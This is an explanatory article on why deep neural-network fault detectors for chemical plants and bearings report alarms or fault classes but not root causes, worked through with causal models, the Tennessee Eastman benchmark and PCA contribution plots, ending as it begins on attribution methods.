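# Deep neural networks as fault detectors: high accuracy and the missing root cause

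## What a fault detector reports and what an operator needs to know

Fault detection and diagnosis is the branch of engineering concerned with noticing that a machine or process has left its acceptable range of behaviour and working out what is wrong. Operators of chemical plants, electric motors, wind turbines and computer systems rely on it because a small uncorrected defect can grow into a stoppage or an accident. *Intelligent Condition Monitoring of Industrial Plants* (Ahang, Charter and colleagues, 2024) follows the control engineer Rolf Isermann in defining a fault as a deviation of some property from standard behaviour beyond what is permissible. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's performance, and it may follow if nobody catches the fault in time.

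Over the past decade, researchers have turned to deep neural networks to detect faults. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training program sets its adjustable numbers, the weights, from examples. "Deep" means that the chain has many layers. Ahang and colleagues searched for papers on machine learning for one simulated chemical plant and found more than 450, with interest in deep methods growing after 2015. The networks score very well on the standard tests, but they usually output an alarm or a fault name from a list, and the operator still has to decide what to do.

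### One alarm, five questions

In a chemical reactor that gives off heat, cooling water carries the heat away, and an automatic controller adjusts the water valve to hold the reactor at its set temperature. Suppose the monitoring software raises an alarm. The operator sees that the reactor temperature has fluctuated, the water is leaving the reactor at an unusual temperature, and the controller has moved the valve. The operator needs to know whether something is wrong, which known fault it is, which sensor readings changed, where the disturbance entered, and what action would remove it.

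At least two faults fit this description. Both are coded faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant that researchers most often use to test process fault detectors.

| Question | Cooling water arrives at the wrong temperature | Cooling-water valve sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Which known fault is it? | IDV4 | IDV14 |
| Which sensors moved? | Reactor temperature, water outlet temperature, valve signal | The same three |
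| Where did the disturbance enter? | The water supply, outside the reactor | The valve |
| What action would remove it? | Restore the supply temperature | Free or replace the valve |

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) puts both faults in the group that acts directly on the reactor and lists the same three variables as highly affected. A detector can distinguish the two faults because the readings change differently over time. But an operator who receives only a list of the sensors whose readings changed cannot tell whether to call the people who run the water supply or those who repair valves.

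Fault detection is deciding that something is wrong, without saying what. Fault diagnosis is deciding which fault is present, usually by choosing from a list of known classes. A symptom is a measured change that a fault produces, possibly far from where the fault began. The root cause is the place where the disturbance entered the system, and correcting it there would remove the downstream symptoms. This idea can be defined exactly using the mathematics of causal models.

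Researchers define "isolation", "identification" and "diagnosis" differently. Ahang and colleagues use "isolation" for finding a fault's location, "identification" for finding its type, magnitude and cause, and "diagnosis" for determining its type, size, location and time in as much detail as possible. A reader who sees that a network diagnoses faults with 99 per cent accuracy should therefore check what the researchers scored, which is usually the network's choice of a fault from a list.

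Knowing where a disturbance entered is often enough to decide what to do, but not always. If the warm water comes from a cooling tower that another company runs, the operator can know the root cause and still be unable to correct it. The only option may be to cut the feed to the reactor, which treats the symptom.

### Diagnosis before deep learning

Engineers used to detect faults using explicit knowledge of the equipment. They wrote physical models and raised an alarm when the residual, the gap between a measurement and the model's estimate, crossed a threshold. They drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the component failures that could cause it, and specialists in rotating machines read frequency spectra of the vibration. Engineers can see the reasons behind the results of these methods, but the methods are laborious, and Ahang and colleagues point out that even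 domain experts struggle to write a precise model of a complex system.

### The classifier and the autoencoder

One of the two common designs for deep detectors is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples. An engineer cuts the sensor record into windows, short stretches of consecutive readings, and labels each one with the fault present at the time. The network computes one score per fault class for each window, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct label. In use, the software reports the class with the highest probability.

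The size of a window depends on how fast the monitored system changes. For bearings, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, used windows of 16,000 vibration readings, or a quarter of a second at 64,000 readings per second. They trained three kinds of network on these windows, including a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a running memory from one reading to the next. Gravanis and colleagues also use an LSTM classifier, for the much slower Tennessee Eastman plant.

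A classifier of this kind assigns probabilities that sum to one over the classes in its training data, so it classifies a fault that nobody has labelled before as one of the known faults or as "normal", sometimes with a high probability.

An autoencoder avoids the need for labelled faults, which is a real attraction because most plants run normally most of the time. It consists of an encoder, which squeezes a window of readings into a much smaller set of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the window from them. The engineer trains it on normal data only, so as to make the reconstruction error small:

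E = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an actual reading and x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction. The narrow middle prevents the network from copying its input, so it has to use regularities in normal operation, such as two flows rising and falling together. A fault that breaks such a regularity makes the reconstruction less accurate, which raises E.

The engineer still has to choose the threshold above which E counts as an alarm. A common choice is the value that only 1 per cent of windows exceed in normal data not used for training. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance, provided that future normal operation resembles those data. A plant that evaluates one window every three minutes evaluates 480 a day, so a 1 per cent threshold means about five false alarms daily. The logic is the same as for the old residual, but a learned model replaces the physical equations.

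An autoencoder indicates whether something is wrong. E is a sum with one term per reading, so the largest terms can also suggest to the operator which sensors moved. However, a large term can belong to a healthy sensor, because every reconstructed value passes through the same narrow layer and a disturbed reading on one sensor can spoil the reconstruction of another.

Anyone who has the file for either network can read every weight and repeat every calculation. The networks are still opaque, because no weight corresponds to a valve, a pipe or a ball in a bearing, and no intermediate number corresponds to a step of reasoning such as "the valve opened because the water was warm". In a physical model, an engineer can point to the heat transfer coefficient and ask whether its value is plausible.

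*Hybrid Diagnostic Framework for Interpretable Bearing Fault Classification* (Saouli, Touba and Boudiaf, 2025) is an extreme case. It cuts a vibration signal into windows of 4,096 readings, turns each window into a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image, and feeds the images to VGG19, a 19-layer network trained on ordinary images in a thousand object categories. A conventional classifier then uses the network's output to sort bearing faults, with a reported accuracy of 100 per cent, although the network itself was given no knowledge of bearings. Decker and colleagues regard the general lack of transparency in such detectors as a major obstacle to using them in industry, since an engineer cannot see whether they reached the right answer for the right reasons.

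### The Tennessee Eastman process

J. J. Downs and E. F. Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a test problem for control strategies, and fault detection researchers later adopted it. It simulates a plant with five main units. Four reactants (A, C, D and E) and an inert substance (B) enter a reactor, which makes two liquid products, G and H, and a by-product, F. The output passes through a condenser to a separator, which splits vapour from liquid. A compressor returns most of the vapour to the reactor, and a stripper purifies the liquid product. Because of this recycle loop, a disturbance that starts in the condenser can reach the reactor's inlet, so the term "upstream" is less helpful here than on a straight production line.

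The simulation has 41 measured variables. Twenty-two are flows, pressures, levels, temperatures and the compressor's power, and the other 19 are chemical analyses of three streams. It also has 12 manipulated variables, which a controller can adjust, such as valve positions. Researchers commonly drop the twelfth, the speed of the agitator in the reactor, which leaves 52 variables. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) uses those 52.

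The faults are predefined disturbances that the user switches on, coded IDV1 to IDV20, though some versions add a twenty-first. The descriptions below follow Gravanis and colleagues.

| Codes | Type | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| IDV1 to IDV7 | Sudden step | Feed composition, feed temperature, cooling-water inlet temperatures, loss of the A feed, loss of pressure in the C supply |
| IDV8 to IDV12 | Random variation | Feed composition, feed temperatures, cooling-water inlet temperatures |
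| IDV13 | Slow drift | Speed of the chemical reactions |
| IDV14 and IDV15 | Sticking valve | Cooling-water valves of the reactor and the condenser |
| IDV16 to IDV20 | Marked "unknown" | Probably heat transfer in the stripper, reactor and condenser (IDV16 to IDV18) and several sticking valves (IDV19); nothing for IDV20 |

Some of these faults are much harder to detect than others. Ahang and colleagues single out IDV3 and IDV9, which both alter the temperature of the D feed, and IDV15.

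Most of the codes name a cause. When a classifier returns "IDV4", the operator knows to look at the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, so it is fair to say that the classifier has found the root cause. It can do this only because someone had already written the cause into the label. The label for IDV20 gives no cause, so even if the classifier identifies it correctly every time, the operator still won't know where to look. Faults in real plants are closer to IDV20, unless someone has investigated each past fault and recorded what started it.

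The plant also runs under feedback control, which moves a fault's symptoms from one variable to another. A feedback controller compares a measurement with its set value and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. When the cooling water suddenly arrives warmer, the reactor temperature rises, and the controller opens the water valve until the temperature returns to its set value. The reactor temperature then looks normal, and the lasting symptom is a valve that is further open than before. Gravanis and colleagues therefore expect to find informative variables among the manipulated ones as well as the measured ones. They add that the controllers respond to most disturbances by making adjustments at the reactor, so the reactor's variables change even when the fault began elsewhere.

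A further difficulty with IDV4 is that the plant does not measure the variable it changes, the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor. The plant measures the water's temperature only where it leaves the reactor. A method that ranks the 52 variables by importance can therefore be entirely correct about the symptoms and still be unable to rank the root cause first, because the root cause is not among the 52. The same is true of the feed temperatures behind IDV3, IDV9 and IDV10.

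### Bearings and the outer-race frequency

The other running example, a ball bearing, is mechanical and much simpler. It has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still in its housing, and a set of balls between them, which a cage keeps evenly spaced. The balls run on tracks called races. Suppose the outer race has a small pit. Each time a ball strikes the pit, the surrounding metal rings like a bell, at a high frequency and only briefly. *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) simulates a signal in which the metal rings at 3,900 hertz (cycles per second), while the strikes come only 110 times a second.

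Geometry determines how often the strikes come. A ball rolls between a moving surface and a fixed one, so its centre travels at half the speed of the inner race. It follows that the cage turns at somewhat less than half the speed of the shaft, at (F/2) × (1 − (B/P) × cos θ) turns per second. Each of the N balls passes the pit once per turn of the cage. Multiplying by N gives the outer-race frequency, or BPFO (ball pass frequency, outer race), in the form printed in *HUST bearing* (2023), the description of a public set of bearing recordings:

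BPFO = (N/2) × F × (1 − (B/P) × cos θ)

F is the number of shaft turns per second, B is the diameter of a ball, and P is the pitch diameter, the mean of the bearing's inner and outer diameters. θ is the angle at which the balls press on the races. For an ordinary ball bearing under a load purely perpendicular to the shaft, θ is zero, so cos θ is 1.

The best-known recordings for testing this come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, the experimenters used electric sparks to cut single pits, 0.007 to 0.040 inches (about 0.2 to 1 millimetre) across, into the inner race, a ball or the outer race of motor bearings. They then ran the motor under loads of 0 to 3 horsepower, at 1,797 down to 1,720 turns per minute. According to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures*, accelerometers on the motor housing took 12,000 readings a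 second, and 48,000 for some faults. The outer race does not turn, so a pit in it stays either inside or outside the zone that carries the load. The experimenters cut pits at 3, 6 and 12 o'clock to see how much the position matters.

The bearing at the drive end is a type 6205. The manufacturer NSK's data sheet for its own version, NSK's *6205 Series*, lists nine balls of 7.938 mm. CWRU used a bearing from SKF, another maker, but *An Optimal Resonant Frequency Band Feature Extraction Method* gives the same 7.938 mm for the CWRU bearing along with a pitch diameter of 39 mm (it prints the two labels the wrong way round). The ratio B/P is then 0.2035. At 1,796 turns per minute the shaft makes 29.93 turns per second, and

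BPFO = 4.5 × 29.93 × (1 − 0.2035) ≈ 107.3 hertz.

Li and colleagues list the outer-race frequency of this bearing as 3.585 times the shaft speed, which again comes to 107.3.

A peak at 107.3 hertz is usually hard to find in the plain frequency spectrum of the vibration. Kim describes one CWRU recording at this speed in which only 0.2 per cent of the energy lies below 500 hertz, while 73.9 per cent lies between 3,000 and 6,000 hertz, where the bearing rings. The useful information is how often the ringing restarts, and envelope analysis is the standard way to extract it. The analyst often filters out everything except the ringing, then computes the envelope, a smooth outline of the vibration's strength at each moment, usually with a Hilbert transform. A Fourier transform of the envelope then gives the envelope spectrum, which shows the frequencies the envelope contains. In Kim's recording,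 the envelope spectrum has a peak near 107.3 hertz that stands 23.5 times above its surroundings, and another at twice that frequency. A healthy bearing shows no such peaks.

An engineer who finds them can explain the diagnosis to anyone. The balls are hitting something on the fixed ring 107 times a second, which is the rate expected from nine balls of this size at this speed. The engineer can measure every quantity in the formula with a caliper or a rev counter. In practice the balls slip a little, so Decker and colleagues allow for a deviation of up to 2 per cent, which here is about 2 hertz either way.

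The method has limits, however. Decker and colleagues show two recordings of genuine outer-ring damage, one with clear peaks at the expected frequencies and one without. Cases like the second are a large part of the reason for using neural networks. The recordings come from the Paderborn dataset, a benchmark for classifying bearing damage published by Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues at Paderborn University. Decker and colleagues use recordings of six healthy bearings, six with artificial damage to the outer ring, and five whose outer rings wore out in accelerated lifetime tests, each at two shaft speeds. Researchers can therefore train a detector on artificial damage and test it on genuine damage, which the CWRU recordings do not allow.

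"Outer-race defect" is a more useful diagnosis than most because it identifies a part the operator can replace. Whether a new bearing solves the problem depends on why the race wore. Saouli and colleagues mention poor lubrication and a misaligned rotor among the usual causes, and a new bearing on a misaligned shaft will wear out too. The CWRU recordings can't be used to identify such causes, because every pit in the recorded bearings was made with a spark-cutting machine.

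## Theory: what a root-cause claim requires

An operator who concludes that warm cooling water caused an alarm is making a counterfactual claim, which is that the alarm would not have gone off if the water had arrived at its usual temperature. Sensors record only what happened, so evidence for the claim has to come from a model of how the plant works or from a test in which someone caused the same fault on purpose.

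*Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl, 2023) separates prediction, intervention and counterfactuals, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranked by difficulty. In the reactor, a wide-open cooling valve often accompanies trouble, so it helps predict a fault. Closing the valve would be an intervention, and it would make the reactor hotter. Whether this alarm would have occurred with the water at its normal temperature is a counterfactual question, which the correlation between open valves and trouble cannot answer.

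Knowing what would have prevented a fault is not always enough to repair it. If a misaligned shaft wore a pit into a bearing, aligning the shaft earlier would have prevented the pit, but aligning it now won't repair the bearing. Correcting the root cause removes the symptoms only if the fault has left no lasting damage.

### Structural causal models and noise terms

A structural causal model makes these questions precise. It consists of one equation per variable:

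Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ)

PAⱼ is the set of parents of Xⱼ, its direct causes among the other variables. The noise term Nⱼ represents everything else that affects Xⱼ. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. The equations work in one direction only, so forcing Xⱼ to a new value changes the variables downstream of it but not its parents.

Take three readings along a production line, each expressed as a deviation from its normal value:

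X1 = N1
X2 = 2·X1 + N2
X3 = X2 + N3

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting gives X3 = 2·N1 + N2 + N3, so X3 has variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and standard deviation 2.45. A detector that reads only X3 and raises an alarm beyond three standard deviations has a threshold of 7.35.

Fault A sets N1 to 5 and fault B sets N3 to 10, with all other noise at zero.

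| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Where the repair belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 5 | 10 | 10 | First component |
| Fault B | 0 | 0 | 10 | Third component |

The detector receives the same number, 10, in both cases and raises the same alarm. A method that divides the detector's output among its inputs must attribute all of it to X3 each time, because X3 is the only input. An operator who then replaces the third component will fix fault B, but if the fault was A, the replacement is wasted and the fault remains.

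Anyone who has all three readings and the equations can calculate the noise terms: N1 = X1, N2 = X2 − 2·X1 and N3 = X3 − X2. They are 5, 0 and 0 for fault A, and 0, 0 and 10 for fault B. The root cause is the variable whose own noise term is abnormal. In fault A, X2 is 4.5 standard deviations from normal, but nothing is wrong at the second component, because its equation gives 10 when X1 is 5.

In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to river flows in the north of England. They compared the flow at a measuring station just below where three rivers meet with the flow at one station upstream on each river. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the lower station was 9.58 standard deviations above its average. Given the upstream flows, it was only 2.39 standard deviations from its expected value, below their threshold of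 2.5. Nearly all of the extreme flow had come from upstream.

The simpler method of picking the most extreme reading can fail, as Janzing and colleagues show with a small example. Let Y = X + N, where X and N each have variance 1. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3, or 2.1 of its own standard deviations. Y is slightly more extreme than X, even though X contributed more to Y than N did.

### Sharing one outlier among several noise terms

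With a single abnormal noise term, reading off the recovered values is enough. When several are somewhat unusual, someone has to decide how much each contributed. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, a later paper from the same Amazon group, first put the outlier on a common scale:

S(x) = −log P(a normal reading is at least as extreme as x)

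For X3 = 10 the probability is about 4.5 in 100,000, so S is 10.0 with natural logarithms.

They then apply the counterfactual question to each noise term. They replace its observed value with random draws from its normal distribution, keep the other terms as they were, and calculate the probability that X3 would still be at least as extreme. In fault A, randomising N1 cuts that probability from 1 to about 6 in 10 million, while randomising N3 cuts it only to one half.

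The size of the drop depends on which other terms have already been randomised. The contribution of Nⱼ is therefore an average over every possible order, called its Shapley value after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley:

φ(j) = (1/n!) Σ [log P(before randomising Nⱼ) − log P(after randomising Nⱼ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n noise terms, and P is again the chance that X3 is at least as extreme as observed. The contributions add up to S. SHAP uses the same averaging, but on a network's inputs rather than a plant's noise terms.

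Strobl studies diseases and starts from a yes-or-no diagnosis, so his method also suits an alarm, which is either on or off. His scores add up to the probability of the diagnosis given this patient's noise terms, minus its probability in the whole population. For the chain, this total is 1 minus the detector's false alarm rate of 0.0027, or 0.9973. Both calculations give the following rounded results.

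| | N1 | N2 | N3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A, Budhathoki and colleagues | 11.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 10.0 |
| Fault A, Strobl | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.997 |
| Fault B, Budhathoki and colleagues | −12.3 | −4.6 | 26.9 | 10.0 |
| Fault B, Strobl | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.944 | 0.997 |

Both methods rank N1 first for fault A and N3 first for fault B, a distinction the detector could not make. N1 ordinarily moves X3 by about two units in either direction. Once N3 is back to normal, letting N1 vary as well makes a reading of 10 more likely than keeping N1 at its actual value of 0. The negative numbers arise because the formula counts that value as having made the alarm less likely.

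Strobl objects that the Amazon score covers events at least as extreme as the one observed, so it identifies the causes of being even worse off than this patient. His own scores also need careful interpretation, because he describes earlier work that treated any positive score as a root cause, and under that rule fault B would have three root causes.

The scores also do not measure how much a repair would help. Budhathoki and colleagues consider Y = α·X + N, where X and N have the same variance and happen to take the same value. The split of the score between them does not depend on α. If α is 10 and both values are 2, then Y is 22. Correcting X to 0 lowers Y to 2, while correcting N to 0 lowers it only to 20. They add that the effect fades quickly in models with more variables.

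### What the calculation takes for granted

The Amazon method needs a known causal graph without loops, and this graph may not match the plant diagram. In its example of a retail website, the web service calls the database, but delays travel from the database to the web service, so every arrow has to be reversed. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (Strobl and Lasko, 2022) avoids needing a graph in advance by restricting the form of the equations and learning the graph from data.

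The equations must also be invertible, meaning that the readings determine each noise value. A sensor that shows 200 °C for every temperature above 200 °C breaks this condition, because very different disturbances produce the same reading.

Few plants come with exact equations, so in practice people fit them to data from normal operation. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, point out that these fitted equations are unreliable for the outliers a root-cause analysis has to explain, because outliers lie where the training data are sparsest. In the chain, X1 goes beyond ±3 only about once in 370 readings during normal operation. If a fitted curve gives X2 = 8 when X1 is 5, instead of the correct 10, Fault A leaves an unexplained difference of 2 at the second component, and that healthy component appears to have a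 two-standard-deviation fault.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The 52 variables of the Tennessee Eastman plant have about 4.5 quadrillion subsets, so a program has to sample the orders. Okati and colleagues avoid this computation by assuming a single root cause. They prove that a weak anomaly rarely produces a much stronger one. On the S scale, the chance of the score growing by Δ from cause to effect is at most about e^(−Δ). This justifies ranking variables by S when the causal graph is unknown. In fault A the scores fall along the line, from 14.4 to 11.8 to 10.0, so the first component ranks first. However, the guarantee is weak for small gaps, and the ranking would still be wrong in the example with Y = X + N.

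A fault can also lie in a connection. Suppose the factor 2 in the second equation becomes 10 while X1 is 1. X2 is then 10, and the original equation gives N2 = 8, so the change appears as an abnormal noise term for X2. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) shows that a changed equation can always be rewritten this way. But the operator might want to know whether the component or its link to a neighbour has failed. To distinguish the two, *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) gives each link its own noise term.

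The most troublesome assumption is that nothing outside the model affects two variables at once. Rain violates this assumption for the rivers. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that their method still works with such hidden common causes as long as the equations are right, but fitting the equations to data would then give biased coefficients. They avoided the bias by using physical knowledge instead of fitting. Most water that passes the upper stations reaches the lower one, so they added the three flows.

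Without such knowledge, the data may not identify a unique set of root causes. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a variable X that affects Y, with a hidden cause acting on both. A fault in X alone can change the relation between X and Y, so that Y seems faulty too. A fault in X alone and faults in both X and Y may then explain the normal and faulty recordings equally well. More generally, if one set of root causes fits, every larger set also fits, so preferring the smallest set is an extra assumption.

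### Faults under feedback control

Chemical plants break the rule against loops all the time, because reactor temperature affects the cooling valve and the valve affects the temperature. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, reduces a controller to two equations:

dO/dt = k·(R − P)
P = O + D

P is the controlled quantity, R its set value, O the controller's output and D the disturbance. If D is constant, the controller stops adjusting only when P equals R, at which point O equals R − D. The disturbance then no longer shows in P but appears in O with its sign reversed.

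Kennaway simulated this with a slowly varying disturbance, D. Although D acts directly on P, their correlation was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero in his runs. D and the controller's output, O, have no direct link, but their correlation was −0.999. Anyone who uses correlation to look for the cause will therefore be drawn to O.

IDV4, the cooling-water fault, behaves in the same way. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists the plant's normal values as 120.40 °C for the reactor temperature and 41.1 per cent for the cooling-water valve setting. During the fault, only the valve setting stays away from its normal value.

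A test can miss such a fault if it measures the wrong feature of the signals. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, added small random switches to one set value of the simulated plant and measured how three readings responded, in ten runs per condition. Their test separated a loss of the A feed (IDV6) from normal operation, but showed no difference between IDV4 and normal operation. They count this as a false alarm avoided, because the controller had compensated for the fault. However, their calculation leaves out the steady level of each signal, and IDV4 shows up in the steady level of the valve. The result is therefore a missed fault for an operator who wants to know that the water is warm.

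Noise terms can handle feedback if the model includes time. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2024) gives each variable a separate copy at every time step. The temperature then affects the valve a moment later, and the valve affects the temperature a moment after that, so the loop becomes a chain. Under IDV4 the valve follows its controller's signal, so its noise term is normal. The temperature equation fails because the reactor is hotter than it should be with the valve this far open. In Kennaway's model the same subtraction, D = P − O, recovers the disturbance exactly.

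This requires a correct model of the loop, and the number of noise terms grows with every time step. Weilbach and colleagues therefore test one replacement at a time, reasoning that two root causes rarely occur at the same time.

### Root causes that no sensor measures

The abnormal noise term for IDV4 belongs to the reactor temperature, although nothing is wrong with the reactor. The plant does not measure the temperature of the incoming water, so its effect appears in the noise term of the first measured variable it reaches. Budhathoki and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the root causes are among the variables. Schkoda and Janzing, who allow for unmeasured ones, conclude that a method can at best find the earliest measured variables that the disturbance affected.

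That is still useful to the operator, who learns that something unmeasured is heating the reactor. The cause could be warm cooling water, poor heat transfer, or a change in the reaction itself. A thermometer on the water inlet would distinguish the first cause from the other two, and analyzing the existing 52 variables can't fully replace that measurement.

Feedback makes the search harder still. Schkoda and Janzing's method needs no graph and returns a shortlist containing the root cause and any of its parents that lie on a loop with it. For IDV4, the shortlist could contain both the temperature and the valve. The method then drops variables whose readings look normal. The proofs assume that exact cancellations don't occur because they would be unlikely coincidences, but a good controller is designed to produce one. If the temperature is back at its set value, this step could remove it and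 leave only the valve.

Some researchers define the valve as the correct answer. *Root-KGD* (2024) combines plant data with a hand-built graph of streams, devices and variables. For IDV4, the paper acknowledges the missing measurement and the feedback but still takes the cooling-water flow as the "root cause variable", and its method ranks that flow first. By the definition used here, the flow is a symptom, because the valve was working properly and returning it to its old setting would overheat the reactor.

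The same graph also contains streams and devices, which no sensor measures, and the ranking among these is better. The reactor's cooling-water stream, where the disturbance entered, ranks first. For IDV12, the matching fault in the condenser's cooling water, the correct stream ranks only fifth, behind the condenser and the separator.

### When a list of known causes is enough

This theory can seem unnecessary, because a classifier trained on labelled causes returns the cause even when no sensor measures it. The classifier that Gravanis and colleagues examined recognises IDV11, a random variation in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, with 99 per cent accuracy. Noise-term attribution on the same readings could trace the fault only as far as the reactor.

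This argument is strong, and it is consistent with the claim that root causes are counterfactual. The labels record causal knowledge, because whoever made the training data switched the disturbance on and saw the symptoms follow. The operator can look up the repair without a structural model if the labels name causes and cover every fault that can occur, faults come one at a time, and each leaves a distinct pattern. A well-studied machine with a few common failures may come close to meeting these conditions.

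The three-variable chain shows what happens when a fault is not on the list. Suppose a simple classifier stores the readings for fault A (5, 10, 10) and fault B (0, 0, 10) and returns whichever is nearer. A new fault sets N2 to 10, which gives readings of (0, 10, 10). These are 5 units from fault A and 10 from fault B, so the classifier returns A and the operator is directed to the first component, whose reading is normal. The equations give noise terms of (0, 10, 0), which identify the second component without any earlier example of the fault.

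A new cause may also look almost exactly like a listed one. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compares IDV6 with an attack in which an intruder commands the A feed valve to close. In both cases the measured flow of A drops abruptly, and the curves are almost identical. A classifier with a class for IDV6 but none for attacks would probably return IDV6, and the operator would look for a supply problem.

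Simultaneous faults cause a similar error. If A and B occur together, the readings are 5, 10 and 20, which are again nearest to fault A, so the classifier returns A alone. The equations give noise terms of 5, 0 and 10, which show both faults. Combinations could in principle be added to the classifier's list, but 20 faults make 190 pairs, and someone would have to record examples of each. Two faults may also cancel. If N1 is 5 and N2 is −10, X2 and X3 both read zero, and a detector on X3 raises no alarm. The equations would still reveal both faults, but without an alarm nobody may think to use them.

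The labels in a list must also name root causes. If IDV4 were labelled "cooling-water flow", even a perfect classifier would return a symptom whenever that fault occurred. Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. Strobl and Lasko stress that patients with the same diagnosis may have different root causes, so predicting the diagnosis correctly does not show what to treat.

Finally, a class name gives no evidence about the current case. An accuracy of 99 per cent is an average over test data, so the operator cannot tell from it whether today's alarm is one of the errors. With noise terms, the operator can check the reasoning step by step, for instance by confirming that X2 is twice X1, as it should be. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A bare "IDV4" may be enough if the operator only has to measure the water temperature, which takes a minute, but shutting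 down a reactor to take out a valve calls for more evidence.

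## Theory: what attribution methods compute and where they mislead

An attribution method divides one output of a detector among its inputs, giving each sensor reading a score for its share. An engineer can apply it to a trained network without a causal graph or any record of past faults. The operator then sees an alarm with a ranked list of sensors and may be tempted to start repairs at the top of the list.

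Process engineers were already making such lists with linear models in the 1990s. These models are small enough that we can work out by hand how a healthy sensor can get the highest score.

### Contribution plots and smearing

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a plant's readings vary together. The engineer collects readings from normal operation, expresses each as a deviation from its mean, and usually rescales them to equal variance. A few directions, the principal components, account for most of the normal variation. The remaining directions form the residual space, in which normal readings hardly move. If the columns of a matrix P̃ are the residual directions, the residual of a new set of readings x and its squared prediction error (SPE) are

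x̃ = P̃P̃ᵀx
SPE = Σᵢ x̃ᵢ²

The software raises an alarm when the SPE crosses a threshold. The SPE is the linear version of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. PCA compresses the readings into a few numbers and rebuilds the readings from them, and x̃ is the difference between the original and rebuilt readings. A contribution plot is a bar chart with one bar of height x̃ᵢ² per sensor.

Suppose a plant has two sensors. In normal operation, 0.6 times the first sensor's deviation plus 0.8 times the second's stays close to zero, so the residual direction is (0.6, 0.8). This example leaves out rescaling, which would make the two weights equal. Sensor 1 then develops an error of 5 while the plant stays at its normal values. The residual has length 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the SPE is its square, 9.

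| | Reading | Residual | Contribution | Reconstruction-based contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 (faulty) | 5 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Sensor 2 (healthy) | 0 | 2.4 | 5.76 | 9 |

The healthy sensor gets a taller bar than the faulty one. A larger error would not change this, because both bars grow in proportion. The error in one sensor spreads to the scores of others, an effect engineers call smearing.

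The last column uses the method from *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008), which calculates how far the SPE would fall if one sensor's reading were replaced by the value that best fits the others. The formula is x̃ᵢ²/c̃ᵢᵢ, where c̃ᵢᵢ is the sensor's diagonal entry in P̃P̃ᵀ, here 0.36 and 0.64. Both sensors score 9, which is correct because either could be at fault. Sensor 1 may be reading 5 too high, or the plant may have moved to (5, −3.75), a normal state, with sensor 2 reading 3.75 too high. The SPE is the same in both cases.

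Alcala and Qin prove that when a single sensor fails and its error is much larger than the normal variation, its reconstruction-based contribution is at least as high as any other sensor's. Ordinary contributions don't have this guarantee. In a simulation with six sensors and moderate errors, reconstruction-based contributions identified the right sensor for 91 per cent of the faults detected using the squared prediction error (SPE), compared with 78 per cent for ordinary contributions.

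The guarantee does not extend to two simultaneous faults, according to *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013). For example, suppose three thermometers in the same tank normally agree, but two drift upwards by 3 degrees, so the deviations are 3, 3 and 0. The residuals are then 1, 1 and −2, and the reconstruction-based contributions are 1.5, 1.5 and 6. The healthy thermometer gets the highest score because raising its reading by 3 degrees would restore the agreement completely. Identifying it as faulty would be reasonable if only one sensor could fail.

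Van den Kerkhof and colleagues trace smearing to the compression step, which mixes all the readings before the model rebuilds each one. They find that smearing tends to be worse between sensors that are correlated in normal operation, and that it depends on how many components the engineer keeps. They advise using contributions only when the components have a sound physical interpretation, which the middle layer of a deep autoencoder rarely has.

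### Three ways to divide a network's output

Nguyen and Chioua (2024), in *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compare the explanations researchers now attach to deep fault detectors with PCA contribution plots, because both show which variables drive a result. They are calculated differently, however. Below, F(x) is a single number from the network, such as its score for IDV4, the warm cooling-water fault.

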